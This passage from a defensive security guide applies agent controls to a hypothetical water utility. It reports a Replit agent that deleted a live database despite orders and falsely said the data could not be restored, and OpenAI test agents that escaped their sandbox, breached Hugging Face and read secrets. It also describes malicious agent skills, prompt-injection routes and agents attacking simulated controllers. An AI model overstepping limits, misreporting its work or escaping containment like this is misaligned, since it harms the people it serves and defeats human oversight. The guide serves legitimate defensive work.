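Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, reported in July 2025 that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

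Lemkin's ban on changes was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. A database that rejected deletions from the agent's account would have enforced it. The maintenance agent's narrower role only lets it open orders and write notes, but the utility might later want it to merge duplicate orders or tidy the document store. Before allowing that, the utility should turn on versioning, so that earlier text is kept after each edit, and make deletions move files to a holding area that the agent cannot empty.

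Backups need their own login, which neither the agent nor the software around it holds. Many organisations already keep a copy that nobody can change for a fixed period, to protect against criminals who encrypt data for ransom, and it also protects against an agent. Staff should practise restoring this copy, and should not rely on the agent to tell them what they can recover.

Damage that builds up slowly is harder to repair. If the agent merges the wrong orders for three months and the utility keeps backups for 30 days, every backup contains errors. Restoring an older copy, if one existed, would also erase three months of work by staff. The system should record which agent run made each change, so that staff can reverse the agent's changes without losing their own.

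The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends being able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. To do this, the utility needs to save the agent's instructions, settings and memory, and record the model version. Staff should check the saved memory before they restore it, because it may contain the false note about dosing pump 2.

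## Limiting what agents can reach on the network

Network limits matter most when other controls fail. If injected text gets past the water utility's permissions and data rules, the maintenance agent can still contact only the computers the network allows.

The basic methods are much older than agents. A firewall is a device or program that allows or blocks connections, usually based on the addresses at each end and the type of traffic. Segmentation divides a network into zones, with firewalls between them, so that a break-in to one does not give access to the others. A virus on a payroll laptop, for instance, should not be able to reach the computers that control chlorine dosing. Egress control limits which outside addresses a system may contact. Zero trust is the principle that being inside the network is no reason to trust a computer, so every request must be checked for who is making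 it and what they are allowed to do. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends aligning controls on agents with zero trust.

The maintenance agent is hard to fit into these zones because it has to combine information from several of them. It reads plant data and email from strangers in the same run, so anyone who hijacks it can use both connections.

### Where the agent runs and what it may contact

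Installing the agent's software in a sandbox would be safer than installing it on an ordinary office server next to the billing system. The sandbox could be a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, in its own network zone. The Australian-led guidance recommends this kind of isolation, with high-risk agents in separate zones and no agent able to write to the logs.

The agent should reach its tools through a gateway, a program that receives each tool call, checks it, attaches the right token and passes it on. The agent's machine then needs access to only one internal address instead of five, and staff have one log to read. But a gateway also collects valuable data, such as keys, in one place. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a breach of the data held by LiteLLM, a hub that connects companies to several commercial models, would expose a customer's keys for all those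 models.

The utility could therefore use two gateways, one for tools and one for the model, which runs on the supplier's servers. Its list of allowed connections might look like this:

| From | To | Why the agent needs it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' computers | Agent | Staff ask questions and read the answers | Office network only |
| Agent | Tool gateway | Every tool call goes this way | No direct contact with any tool |
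| Tool gateway | Mail server | Fault reports arrive by email | Search the maintenance mail; no sending |
| Tool gateway | Exported copy of plant readings | The agent checks temperatures | Read only; no route into the plant |
| Tool gateway | Repair history and work-order system | The agent looks up repairs and opens orders | No editing or closing |
| Tool gateway | Memory store | The agent keeps notes between runs | The agent's own notes only |
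| Tool gateway | Login and policy services | The gateway obtains tokens and checks each call | No changes to roles |
| Agent | Model gateway | Each step of a run needs the model | Model requests only |
| Model gateway | Model supplier | The model runs there | One outside address, under the utility's account |

The firewall blocks everything else, including the plant network, the 2,000 sensors and cameras, and the open web. The agent's machine cannot download software, so IT updates it by building a new copy and replacing the old one. Name lookups go to an internal server that resolves only the names on this list, because the attack on Claude Code described earlier sent secrets out inside a lookup.

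The tool gateway can reach the utility's records but not the internet, and the model gateway can reach the internet but not the records. An attacker who breaks into only one of them still lacks a complete route from the records to the internet.

IT should also list the services the agent shares with other systems, such as logins, backups and software updates. If two machines can both read from and write to a shared service, they can exchange data through it even when a firewall stops them from contacting each other directly.

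### Why an address list falls short

Data can still leave through allowed connections. EchoLeak, for example, sent stolen data through a Microsoft service that the victim's app trusted. If an agent copied a confidential email into a work order, the email would reach contractors without the agent contacting any outside address.

An attacker with an account at the model supplier could also use it to get data out of the network, because a firewall rule that allows the supplier's address allows traffic to both the utility's account and the attacker's. The model gateway can prevent this by attaching the utility's own key to requests and rejecting any that carry a different one.

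Address lists are least useful for an agent that works through a web browser. If the utility's work-order system were a website, reading an order and closing it would use the same address. An agent that compares pump parts across manufacturers' sites needs access to much of the open web. Restricting the browser's controls does not help much either. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped a browser agent from opening a particular site directly, but it reached the site through a search engine.

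Their system instead checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, in four steps:

1. The site's developers publish a map that gives the meaning of each important request. In the paper's Amazon example, one request means "view cart" and another means "place order".
2. The developers, or someone else the user trusts, write rules in those terms, such as allowing an order up to a chosen price.
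3. A language model reads the user's task and selects the narrowest set of rules that covers it, and the user confirms the choice. The model has not yet read any web pages, so a malicious page cannot influence it.
4. A browser extension checks every request against the rules and blocks the rest, including requests to unrelated sites.

The rules can also count requests. Otherwise, an agent with a $50 limit could place two orders for $49.

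To test the enforcement, the researchers allowed an agent to read and write issues on GitLab. They then ran 12 scripts that imitated a completely hijacked agent, for example by trying to delete projects or steal access keys. ceLLMate blocked all 12 but made pages take 7 to 15 per cent longer to load. Every script needed an action that the rules prohibited, so the test shows that the enforcement works, but not what share of real attacks it would stop.

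Choosing the rules was harder. Three language models selected the right ones for at least 94 per cent of tasks in each category, but on shopping tasks that also required a value, such as a maximum price, two of them got everything right less than 85 per cent of the time.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate cannot prevent an agent from misusing a permitted action. An agent that may write comments could paste a secret into one, because the system does not track where data came from. ceLLMate also adds no protection for anything its maps leave out, and the researchers built the GitLab map by hand. The system does not cover WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates.

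This approach would suit a work-order website, because the utility could ask the vendor for a map or have its own IT staff write one. It is much less suited to research across dozens of manufacturers' sites, which the utility could give to a separate agent with no access to email or plant data. If a malicious page hijacked that agent, the agent would have little to leak beyond a list of pump parts.

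### Tools and add-ons from outside

Many agents get their tools from third-party servers, which often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each server sends the agent descriptions of its tools, and these become part of the text that the model processes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that a web browser can check that a program from another site has not changed since the page's developer approved it. Agents generally lack an equivalent check for tool descriptions. The Australian Signals Directorate says that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommends a standard description format that avoids sales language.

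Skills are add-ons for agents that consist of written instructions and sometimes code. In early 2026, attackers published many malicious skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the agent OpenClaw. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators traced at least 1,184 of them to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers gave the skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. The skills stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Publishing a skill required only a single file and an account more than a week old.

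Many malicious agent skills work much like ordinary malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3 per cent contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A small number used techniques with no equivalent in ordinary malicious packages, such as rewriting the agent's identity and goals.

Attackers can also exploit agents that get a name wrong. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes attackers who register names that models tend to make up, so that an agent requesting a skill by the wrong name gets the attacker's version. ClawHub replied that registering a name was not enough for an attack to succeed, because its automated reviews and scans block malicious releases. It was still considering reserving high-risk names and making agents look up a skill before installing it.

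The scans are less reassuring than that reply suggests. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an analysis in which three scanners checked 67,453 submissions. More than 80 per cent of the skills flagged as malicious were flagged by only one scanner, and all three agreed on 0.69 per cent. Some of those flags may be false alarms, but a single scan is not enough to establish whether a skill is safe. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) notes that the danger in a skill can lie in its plain-language instructions, which conventional malware research does not fully cover.

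Even a careful review of a server can go out of date. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6 per cent had changed what they advertised while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes may be harmless, since even a rewritten description counts as a change. But 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name, and existing users get no notice of this through the protocol.

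Kraishan found that servers with such silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious weakness. A server's popularity was a poor indicator of its safety. The scanner found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, but it searched only for known patterns.

The Australian-led guidance recommends an approved list of tools and versions, with regular checks. The utility's tool gateway could store a fingerprint of each approved description and block any tool whose description changes. This would miss a change in what an outside server does if the description stayed the same, which is a good reason to run important tools in-house. The agent should not be able to add tools itself.

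A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. The same guidance refers buyers of agent systems to CISA's advice on these lists. When someone finds a flaw in a common package, the utility can search its lists instead of contacting every supplier. But these lists do not show whether a skill's written instructions are safe, and the owner of a remote server can change its software after supplying the list.

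### Tool servers exposed to the internet

The utility's tool gateway should accept connections only from inside the utility's network. Many organisations, and probably many hobbyists, have put their tool servers on the open internet. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, began looking for these servers only on 24 April, so part of the rise is probably due to better coverage. In the April data, 687 servers offered control of the underlying computer, such as running commands, and 74 dealt with smart homes or other connected devices. Censys read the servers' lists of tools but didn't try any of them, and it suspected that at least one server with alarming tools was a decoy.

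In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55 per cent let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers they sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database that its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could access more than 5,000 records, including names, telephone numbers and home or business addresses.

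Padilla (2026) tested 414 live servers in July for *Exposed by Design* and found 68 flaws serious enough to report. The study also found that 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth, the standard for issuing limited tokens. Servers without OAuth are not necessarily open to everyone, because they can use a fixed key instead. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, about 70 per cent lacked OAuth, but two-fifths of those had a fixed key or token.

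Padilla also found that 41.6 per cent of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later. Padilla attributes this to developers who deploy quickly without a security review, though some of the servers may have been short tests. An organisation that checks for exposed servers once a quarter could miss most of the short-lived ones.

The SANS Internet Storm Center suggests searching web server logs for requests to `/mcp` and `/sse`, the usual paths for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. If an organisation has no such server, the requests come from someone looking for one. If it has one, staff should confirm that it requires a login and that nobody can reach it from the internet.

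This kind of exposure is an old mistake. Cybersecurity Dive reported Censys figures showing 138,000 industrial devices on the open internet in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face mentioned earlier happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out, apparently to find the test answers.

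Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew who was responsible. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with public models. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the break-in with its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI said that agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

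| Protection | What failed | What worked | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The tests had no direct internet access, but a shared service gave the agents an indirect route | Network controls blocked at least one direct attempt | OpenAI now requires virtual machines and two separate layers of network limits for high-risk tests |
| Shared services | Agents in separate tests exchanged messages through an internal software store | Repairs in early July closed the routes that staff knew about | OpenAI removed the store from the test environment |
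| Credentials | Many tests shared one login, and other people had left Hugging Face keys in public places | Limited permissions stopped one agent from searching more of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI dropped the shared login in early July; Hugging Face later replaced the affected keys |
| Detection | Staff traced an alert on 27 June to the agents but let the test continue | Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort alerts, caught the break-in | OpenAI expects staff to pause a test if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes |

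The agents also attacked OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that they could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool, which may become unreliable if an intruder can log in to it.

Some security experts think that ordinary containment would have been enough if OpenAI had done it properly. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, said OpenAI should probably have found a way to air-gap the tests, or cut every connection to the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the tests appeared "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey saw no wholly new method of hacking. All three spoke before the technical report came out,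 but it mostly supports them. It describes a shared login, an indirect route out and an alert that staff did not act on, which would look familiar in many reports about human intruders.

OpenAI repaired the store and resumed the tests on 7 July, but lost containment again on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw. That speed is less familiar in conventional security, which relies heavily on fixing known flaws. Fixing them is little help against an attacker that can find a new one in a day. OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls, so that one unknown flaw can't defeat it. That is also conventional advice, but few organisations follow it everywhere. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, so even companies with large security teams find containment difficult.

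The claim that proper containment is enough can be tested if its proponents specify the controls in advance, such as no network route out, no service shared between tests and an immediate stop at the first serious alert. Otherwise, they could attribute every escape to improper containment. OpenAI's environment had none of these controls, so the incident doesn't show whether they would have worked. An air gap, which removes any network route out, seems the most promising of these for a test laboratory because staff can load the necessary software beforehand.

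An agent that depends on a supplier's model and email from strangers cannot be air-gapped. Containment also does not prevent harm done through permitted connections, such as issuing a needless work order.

The risk also depends on how the model behaves. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it, and found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI made this measurement itself, with the incident in mind, but it suggests that the utility's commercial agent is much less likely to attack anything than the models in those tests.

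The utility's tool gateway is still in much the same position as OpenAI's software store, because the agent must be able to reach it and it can reach several of the utility's other systems. IT should patch the gateway promptly, give it no route to the internet and keep its logs on a machine that neither it nor the agent can alter. An alert should go off whenever the agent's machine tries to contact an address outside the table, because the agent never needs to do so to open work orders.

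## Connecting AI to industrial control systems

The water utility's maintenance agent has so far worked only outside the treatment plant. The managers are now considering a program inside the plant that predicts which pumps will fail, and later an agent that adjusts the chlorine dosing itself.

### AI at each level of a plant

Engineers often map an industrial site with the Purdue model, whose layers run from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA and eight partner agencies used this model in the principles they published in December 2025 to show where organisations use or might use AI.

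| Level | What is there | Uses of AI | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Source of data for models that run elsewhere | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump |
| 1 | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that run control loops | Small predictive models that spot local anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a safe state | The controller that sets the pump's speed |
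| 2 | Supervisory systems and operators' screens for one process | Predictive models that look for early signs of trouble and alert operators | Control-room screens for dosing |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site, such as the historian, a database of past readings | Predictive models that forecast maintenance; recommendations to operators | The record of bearing temperatures |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant and office data together | The maintenance agent |

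Unlike an agent, a typical predictive model in the lower levels takes in a fixed set of numbers, such as temperature and vibration, and produces another number, such as the chance of a failure within a month. It doesn't read text, so nobody can send it instructions by email. It can still be wrong, especially after the plant changes. If the utility fits a new type of pump that normally runs hotter, a model trained on the old pumps may report faults that don't exist.

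The levels describe where software runs, which can differ from what it affects. The maintenance agent is at level 4, but its work orders send a mechanic to equipment at level 0. CISA also warns that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. A controller like that would link level 1 directly to the vendor's servers and bypass every firewall between the plant and the office.

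### Why language models should not make safety decisions

CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial settings. At the utility, one such decision is whether to stop the dosing pump because the water contains too much chlorine.

Their main reason is reliability, because language models can produce false information that looks plausible. It would also be very hard to prove that a model was reliable enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model would fail to stop the pump in no more than one emergency in 10,000, the utility would need about 30,000 realistic tests without a single failure. It would have to start again when the supplier released a new version. A simple cut-off switch is much easier to assess because engineers can examine how each of its few parts might fail.

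Timing is another problem, because a commercial model on a supplier's servers may take several seconds to respond and can't respond at all if the internet connection is down. A delay of several seconds may be tolerable for a chlorine loop that runs once a minute, but not for a loop that has to react in milliseconds. CISA notes that timing limits vary by industry and matter most when AI takes part in control.

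AI systems may also fail to meet the safety certification rules that apply to industrial equipment. Most international AI standards were written for office systems, and auditors may find a model's decisions hard to trace.

Language models have improved since December 2025, which somewhat weakens the reliability argument. A faster model running inside the plant could also reduce delays. But improving a model does not by itself produce the evidence a certifier needs, so the agencies' conclusion still seems right.

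Even when a model only explains an alarm and leaves the decision to the operator, a false explanation may lead the operator to do something dangerous. The control-room screen should therefore show the original readings next to any explanation from a model.

### Adding a failure predictor

The utility can use the December principles to assess its first proposal, the program that predicts pump failures.

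CISA recommends checking whether an established technology would do the job before considering AI. An ordinary program could already alert the utility when a bearing gets too hot, so a predictor is worth adding only if it gives useful extra warning. In the agencies' hypothetical example, a company wants to detect generator failures 30 days ahead, cutting downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. Setting targets like these in advance gives the utility a reason to remove the predictor if it misses them.

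**Staff should first test the predictor away from the live plant.** They can start with old readings and a rough simulation, then connect a real controller to a simulated pump. The predictor should run in the plant only after that, and for the first few months it could make predictions without anyone acting on them. The tests should cover summer and winter, because water temperature and demand change with the seasons.

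The plant should send its readings to the predictor, so that the predictor never needs a standing connection into the plant. The utility can enforce this with a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. An attacker who took over the predictor could then read the data but could not send a command back through the diode. The exported data still needs protection. CISA singles out network diagrams and control logic as information that stays valuable to attackers for years. The utility should leave both out of the export because the predictor doesn't need them.

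**Safety equipment should be independent.** The dosing system should have a separate chlorine sensor and cut-off that work even if the main controller, the predictor and the control-room screens all fail. Neither AI nor the ordinary control system should be able to change the cut-off's settings. This separation is an old rule of functional safety, and it protects against faulty AI without anyone having to predict what the AI will do.

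The agencies advise setting thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI and returns to ordinary automation or manual control. The utility might switch the predictor off if it misses two hourly reports in a row, or if fewer than one in five of its warnings proves correct. Mechanics would then rely on the temperature alarm and their regular inspections. Staff need to practise working this way, because they lose manual skills they don't use.

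**The contract should require an off switch for AI features.** CISA wants operators to control when a product's AI features are on. The contract should also state where the model runs, whether it works without a constant internet connection, and whether the vendor may train on the plant's data. It should require the vendor to tell customers if it discovers that its AI can give bad advice. Before it pays, the utility should test the switch and confirm that the controller keeps working with its AI off.

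The second proposal, an agent that adjusts chlorine dosing, is weak at the first step because the existing control loop already adjusts the dosing. The managers would have to identify something the loop does poorly before an agent could improve on it.

### A hundred false alarms for each real one

A predictor can be very accurate and still be nearly useless as an alarm. Suppose it checks for faults 10,000 times a day, and one check coincides with a real fault. It detects 99 per cent of real faults and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other checks.

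- Real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 a day
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100 a day

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A salesperson could truthfully call this program 99 per cent accurate, but the control room would get an alarm about every 14 minutes, day and night. Investigating each one for five minutes would occupy one person for more than eight hours a day. Operators would soon learn that the alarms are almost always false and might dismiss a real one. CISA warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and it advises comparing the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

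Improving detection hardly helps, because the predictor would still raise 100 false alarms a day even if it caught every fault. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would leave about one false alarm a day, so roughly half of all alarms would be real.

The utility could get closer to that by requiring two warning signs, such as heat and vibration. If each sign gave false alarms on 1 per cent of checks, and they did so independently, both would give a false alarm on only 0.01 per cent of checks. But they would not be fully independent, because a healthy pump working harder may run hotter and vibrate more. The utility would also miss more real faults if it required both signs.

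A cheaper solution is to drop the alarm. Each Monday, a program that predicts failures weeks ahead can give the head of maintenance a list of the five pumps most likely to fail. Mechanics would inspect those five, and a wrong prediction would waste an hour of their time.

The same arithmetic is a strong reason not to let the predictor act automatically. If it could stop pumps, it would stop healthy ones about 100 times a day.

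### Zero trust in a plant

Any AI in the plant will share a network with equipment that predates modern security. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, a guide CISA published with four other US departments and agencies in April 2026, calls the blanket use of office-style zero trust in OT "neither reasonable nor feasible".

Many older controllers cannot check who is sending a command. Even an ordinary security scan, which sends test messages to every device on a network, can knock an old controller offline. To keep login checks from locking operators out in an emergency, the guide requires special accounts that staff can use quickly and that leave a detailed record.

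Since the controllers can't do the checking, the guide puts much of it around them:

- Anyone connecting from outside goes through a jump host, a single well-protected computer that checks their identity and can record the session. Vendors get access only for a set maintenance period.
- The plant and the office have separate login systems, so a stolen office password does not open the plant.
- Firewalls or data diodes separate the zones, and each zone should be able to keep running if staff cut it off from the others. Safety systems get their own zone.
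- Where the equipment allows it, staff set read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller.

The guide also recommends digital signatures over encryption for many messages inside a plant. A signature shows who sent a command and that nobody has changed it. Encryption also hides the contents, but it can add delays, and an expired certificate could stop equipment from communicating. Confidentiality is less important because an attacker gains little by learning a pump's speed at a given moment.

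These rules would limit an AI system much as they limit a person. The maintenance agent's office account should not exist in the plant's login system. If the utility allowed an agent to adjust chlorine, permissions for individual data points could let it change only the target level. Installing the agent would also go through the plant's formal change process, in which engineers, safety staff and operators each review the plan.

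### Recent attacks on plants

Attackers may use AI to break into a plant, or they may attack the AI that the plant uses. The usual defences apply to AI-assisted break-ins, though staff have less time to respond. Defending the plant's own AI requires limiting what it can read and do. Most of the recent evidence concerns AI-assisted break-ins or attacks in which AI had no reported role.

The clearest industrial case of an AI-assisted attack took place in Monterrey, Mexico. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the city's water and drainage utility in January 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office to industrial equipment and identified it as an important target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment. Claude then read the vendor's manuals, compiled a list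 of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the plant.

Dragos, which sells industrial security, found nothing new in the techniques. The AI mainly saved the attacker time and supplied knowledge they seemed to lack. It wrote a 17,000-line attack program from publicly known methods and kept fixing the program during the break-in. A good password at the boundary was still enough to stop it.

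Attacks with AI have since become more common. On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The warning does not show that any of these campaigns reached industrial controllers.

Attackers have done more physical damage by simpler means. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant in Poland. They damaged equipment where the farms connect to the grid, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team. The grid operator lost remote control of the farms, but they kept producing electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the attackers' destructive program.

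A smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) found that attackers had shut down its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water, but operators responded quickly enough to keep the heat on. The attackers had entered through a private mobile network whose settings mistakenly let any device on it contact any other. Surveys suggested that this error was common in Poland. The water utility should check for it at any pumping station with a mobile connection.

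American water systems had a similar weakness. In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems, most often through controllers wired directly to a mobile modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation. US agencies had been warning since April about attacks on controllers by groups linked to Iran, but TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* said it was uncertain who was responsible for the July attacks.

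ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research on an Iran-linked group that attacked industrial controllers without needing unknown software flaws. The group used genuine engineering software so that its connections resembled an engineer's normal work. It changed the controllers' programs and falsified the values that operators saw. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that in such attacks operators see "normal displays" and no alarms go off while the process becomes unsafe.

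This kind of deception would also work on AI. If the utility's predictor and maintenance agent relied on the same falsified readings, both would report that everything was fine, and their agreement might reassure the operators. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or the sound of the machine. At the utility, someone could take a water sample by hand each day and compare it with the readings on the screen.

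None of these accounts describes an attack on a plant's own AI, but that may only be because few plants have connected a language model to anything important. The lack of reported attacks is little evidence of how safe such a connection would be.

### Agents with access to a controller

The Monterrey attacker never got past the plant's boundary. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in China and the UK, tested attacks from inside that boundary by giving AI agents network access to four commercial controllers, each of which ran four simulated industrial processes. The agents knew what physical harm they were supposed to cause, but not how the controller communicated or which of its settings affected the process.

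Across five families of language model, the agents caused lasting harm to the simulated process in 75 of 240 runs (31.3 per cent). They succeeded at least once with every combination of controller and process.

| Where the run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before the agent obtained a valid reading from the controller | 98 |
| After a valid reading, but before the agent changed anything that affected the process | 5 |
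| After such a change, but without lasting harm | 62 |
| Lasting harm | 75 |

Agents failed most often at the start, when they could not work out how to communicate with the controller. They changed something relevant in 137 runs and went on to cause lasting harm in 75 of those, or about 55 per cent. The figure was 44.2 per cent when agents had a limited view of the process and 64.0 per cent when they had a fuller one. Exported plant readings are therefore worth protecting, even though nobody can control a pump with them, because an attacker who also had access to a controller could use them to see whether an attempt was working.

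The processes were simplified simulations, so the results can't be used to estimate the chance of damaging a real plant. The researchers also gave the agents network access, and gaining that access was the step that failed in Monterrey. But the experiment suggests that an unprotected controller is no longer safe just because its workings are obscure, and that precautions that would have made sense 20 years ago matter more now. The FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency advise taking controllers off the open internet, using strong passwords and accepting connections only from expected devices, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

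### The case for more autonomy

Plant operators have good reasons to want AI that acts without waiting for their approval. Industrial equipment already works this way. A controller adjusts a pump thousands of times a day, and a safety cut-off would be useless if someone had to approve each shutdown. CISA and its partners also accept that AI can save money, improve decisions and make equipment more reliable.

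Ordinary control programs handle only situations that an engineer foresaw, and agents might handle others. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that control an automation system through a digital twin, a software copy of the equipment kept current with live data. Other software turns the controllers' raw signals into descriptions of events, such as a part arriving at a station, and the agents respond with commands in a fixed format. In tests, the control loop worked, and extra training on control tasks made the commands more accurate. These results show that the approach is feasible, but they fall far short of showing that it is safe around hazardous chemicals such as chlorine.

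Agents can also help without joining the control loop. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) presents an agent that helps engineers program controllers. This use is much easier to secure because engineers can test the finished program before they install it, and the program will then behave the same way every time.

The speed of attacks is another argument. In Monterrey, the AI identified the link to the plant within hours of entering the office network, and a small utility may have nobody watching its network overnight. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI wants organisations to contain AI-driven attacks automatically.

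Automatic containment can itself cause damage in a plant. CISA cautions that isolating industrial systems may interrupt critical processes, and recommends that security staff and operators agree in advance on what can keep running and for how long. The utility could let its security software immediately cut the connection between the office and the plant, since the plant can run without that connection, but the software should not be able to disconnect a dosing controller. A false alarm would then leave the maintenance agent with old readings for an hour but would not affect the water.

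The same approach would make an agent that adjusts chlorine easier to defend. Engineers would program the controller to accept targets only within a narrow range and to change them slowly. An attacker who took over the agent could still hold the target at the top of the range for weeks, so every value in the range would have to be safe indefinitely. Within those limits, the agent could reasonably act without approval, but it would have little room to improve on the utility's existing control loop.

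## Securing smart devices that agents use or control

The water utility's 2,000 sensors and cameras monitor its reservoirs, pipes and gates, and months can pass before anyone visits a given device. The maintenance agent has no access to these devices yet. The managers would like it to read data from all of them and adjust a few settings, for example to get more frequent readings from a pipe that may be leaking.

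### Old weaknesses, current botnets

Smart devices often ship with a standard password that the owner never changes, and many keep running for years after their last update. In 2016, the Mirai botnet spread by trying about 60 common factory logins on every device it could reach. Criminals used the hijacked cameras, recorders and routers for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. One attack that October hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites hard to reach for hours.

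Mirai's author published its code, and attackers still build on it. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a descendant that relays attackers' traffic through hijacked devices, so the traffic seems to come from the victim. A camera in this botnet may go on filming normally, so the utility might only find out when someone complains. *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (ASCII.jp, 2026) gives a list of the flaws the botnet exploits, compiled by Fortinet, the security company that found it. The years in their catalogue numbers range from 2007 to 2025, and one flaw is in remote terminal units, which link field equipment to industrial control systems.

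The US Department of Justice said that four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, had infected more than three million devices by March 2026, mostly equipment such as video recorders, web cameras and routers. It alleges that KimWolf and JackSkid infected devices that a firewall traditionally separates from the internet, so a firewall at the edge of the network is not enough. American, Canadian and German authorities took down the botnets' online infrastructure that month, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

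The police operation did not end the problem. *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (Tarre, 2026) reported in July that Aisuru accounted for about a third of the attack traffic on one large network, though some of that traffic may predate the operation. By September, attacks were fewer but more intense, according to *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026). In December, *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) identified the two types as routers and cameras. Attackers were still trying to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers, presumably because some owners have never fixed it.

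The familiar remedies are a different password for each device, automatic updates, a network zone that allows contact only with the utility's own server, and a replacement date set by the end of the maker's support. If devices last ten years, the utility has to budget for about 200 new ones every year. This work becomes more urgent once an agent reads data from the devices, because the agent may act on what a hijacked device sends. Before that, a hijacked camera was mainly a problem for whoever received the flood of traffic it sent.

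### Three roles for a device

An agent can control a device or take in text, sound or images from it, and the device can also run an AI model of its own. All three may be true of a modern security camera.

| Role | Example | Conventional controls that still work | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent controls it | A camera that turns on command | Separate logins, encrypted commands, network zones | Limits on each command, enforced outside the model |
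| The agent reads it | A camera that films a notice on a gate | Proof of which device sent the data, and that nobody changed it on the way | Treating words in the data as untrusted; comparing sensors with each other |
| It runs its own model | A camera that recognises people | Signed updates, locked-down hardware | Signing and testing the model too; restricting what it can output |

### Devices that an agent controls

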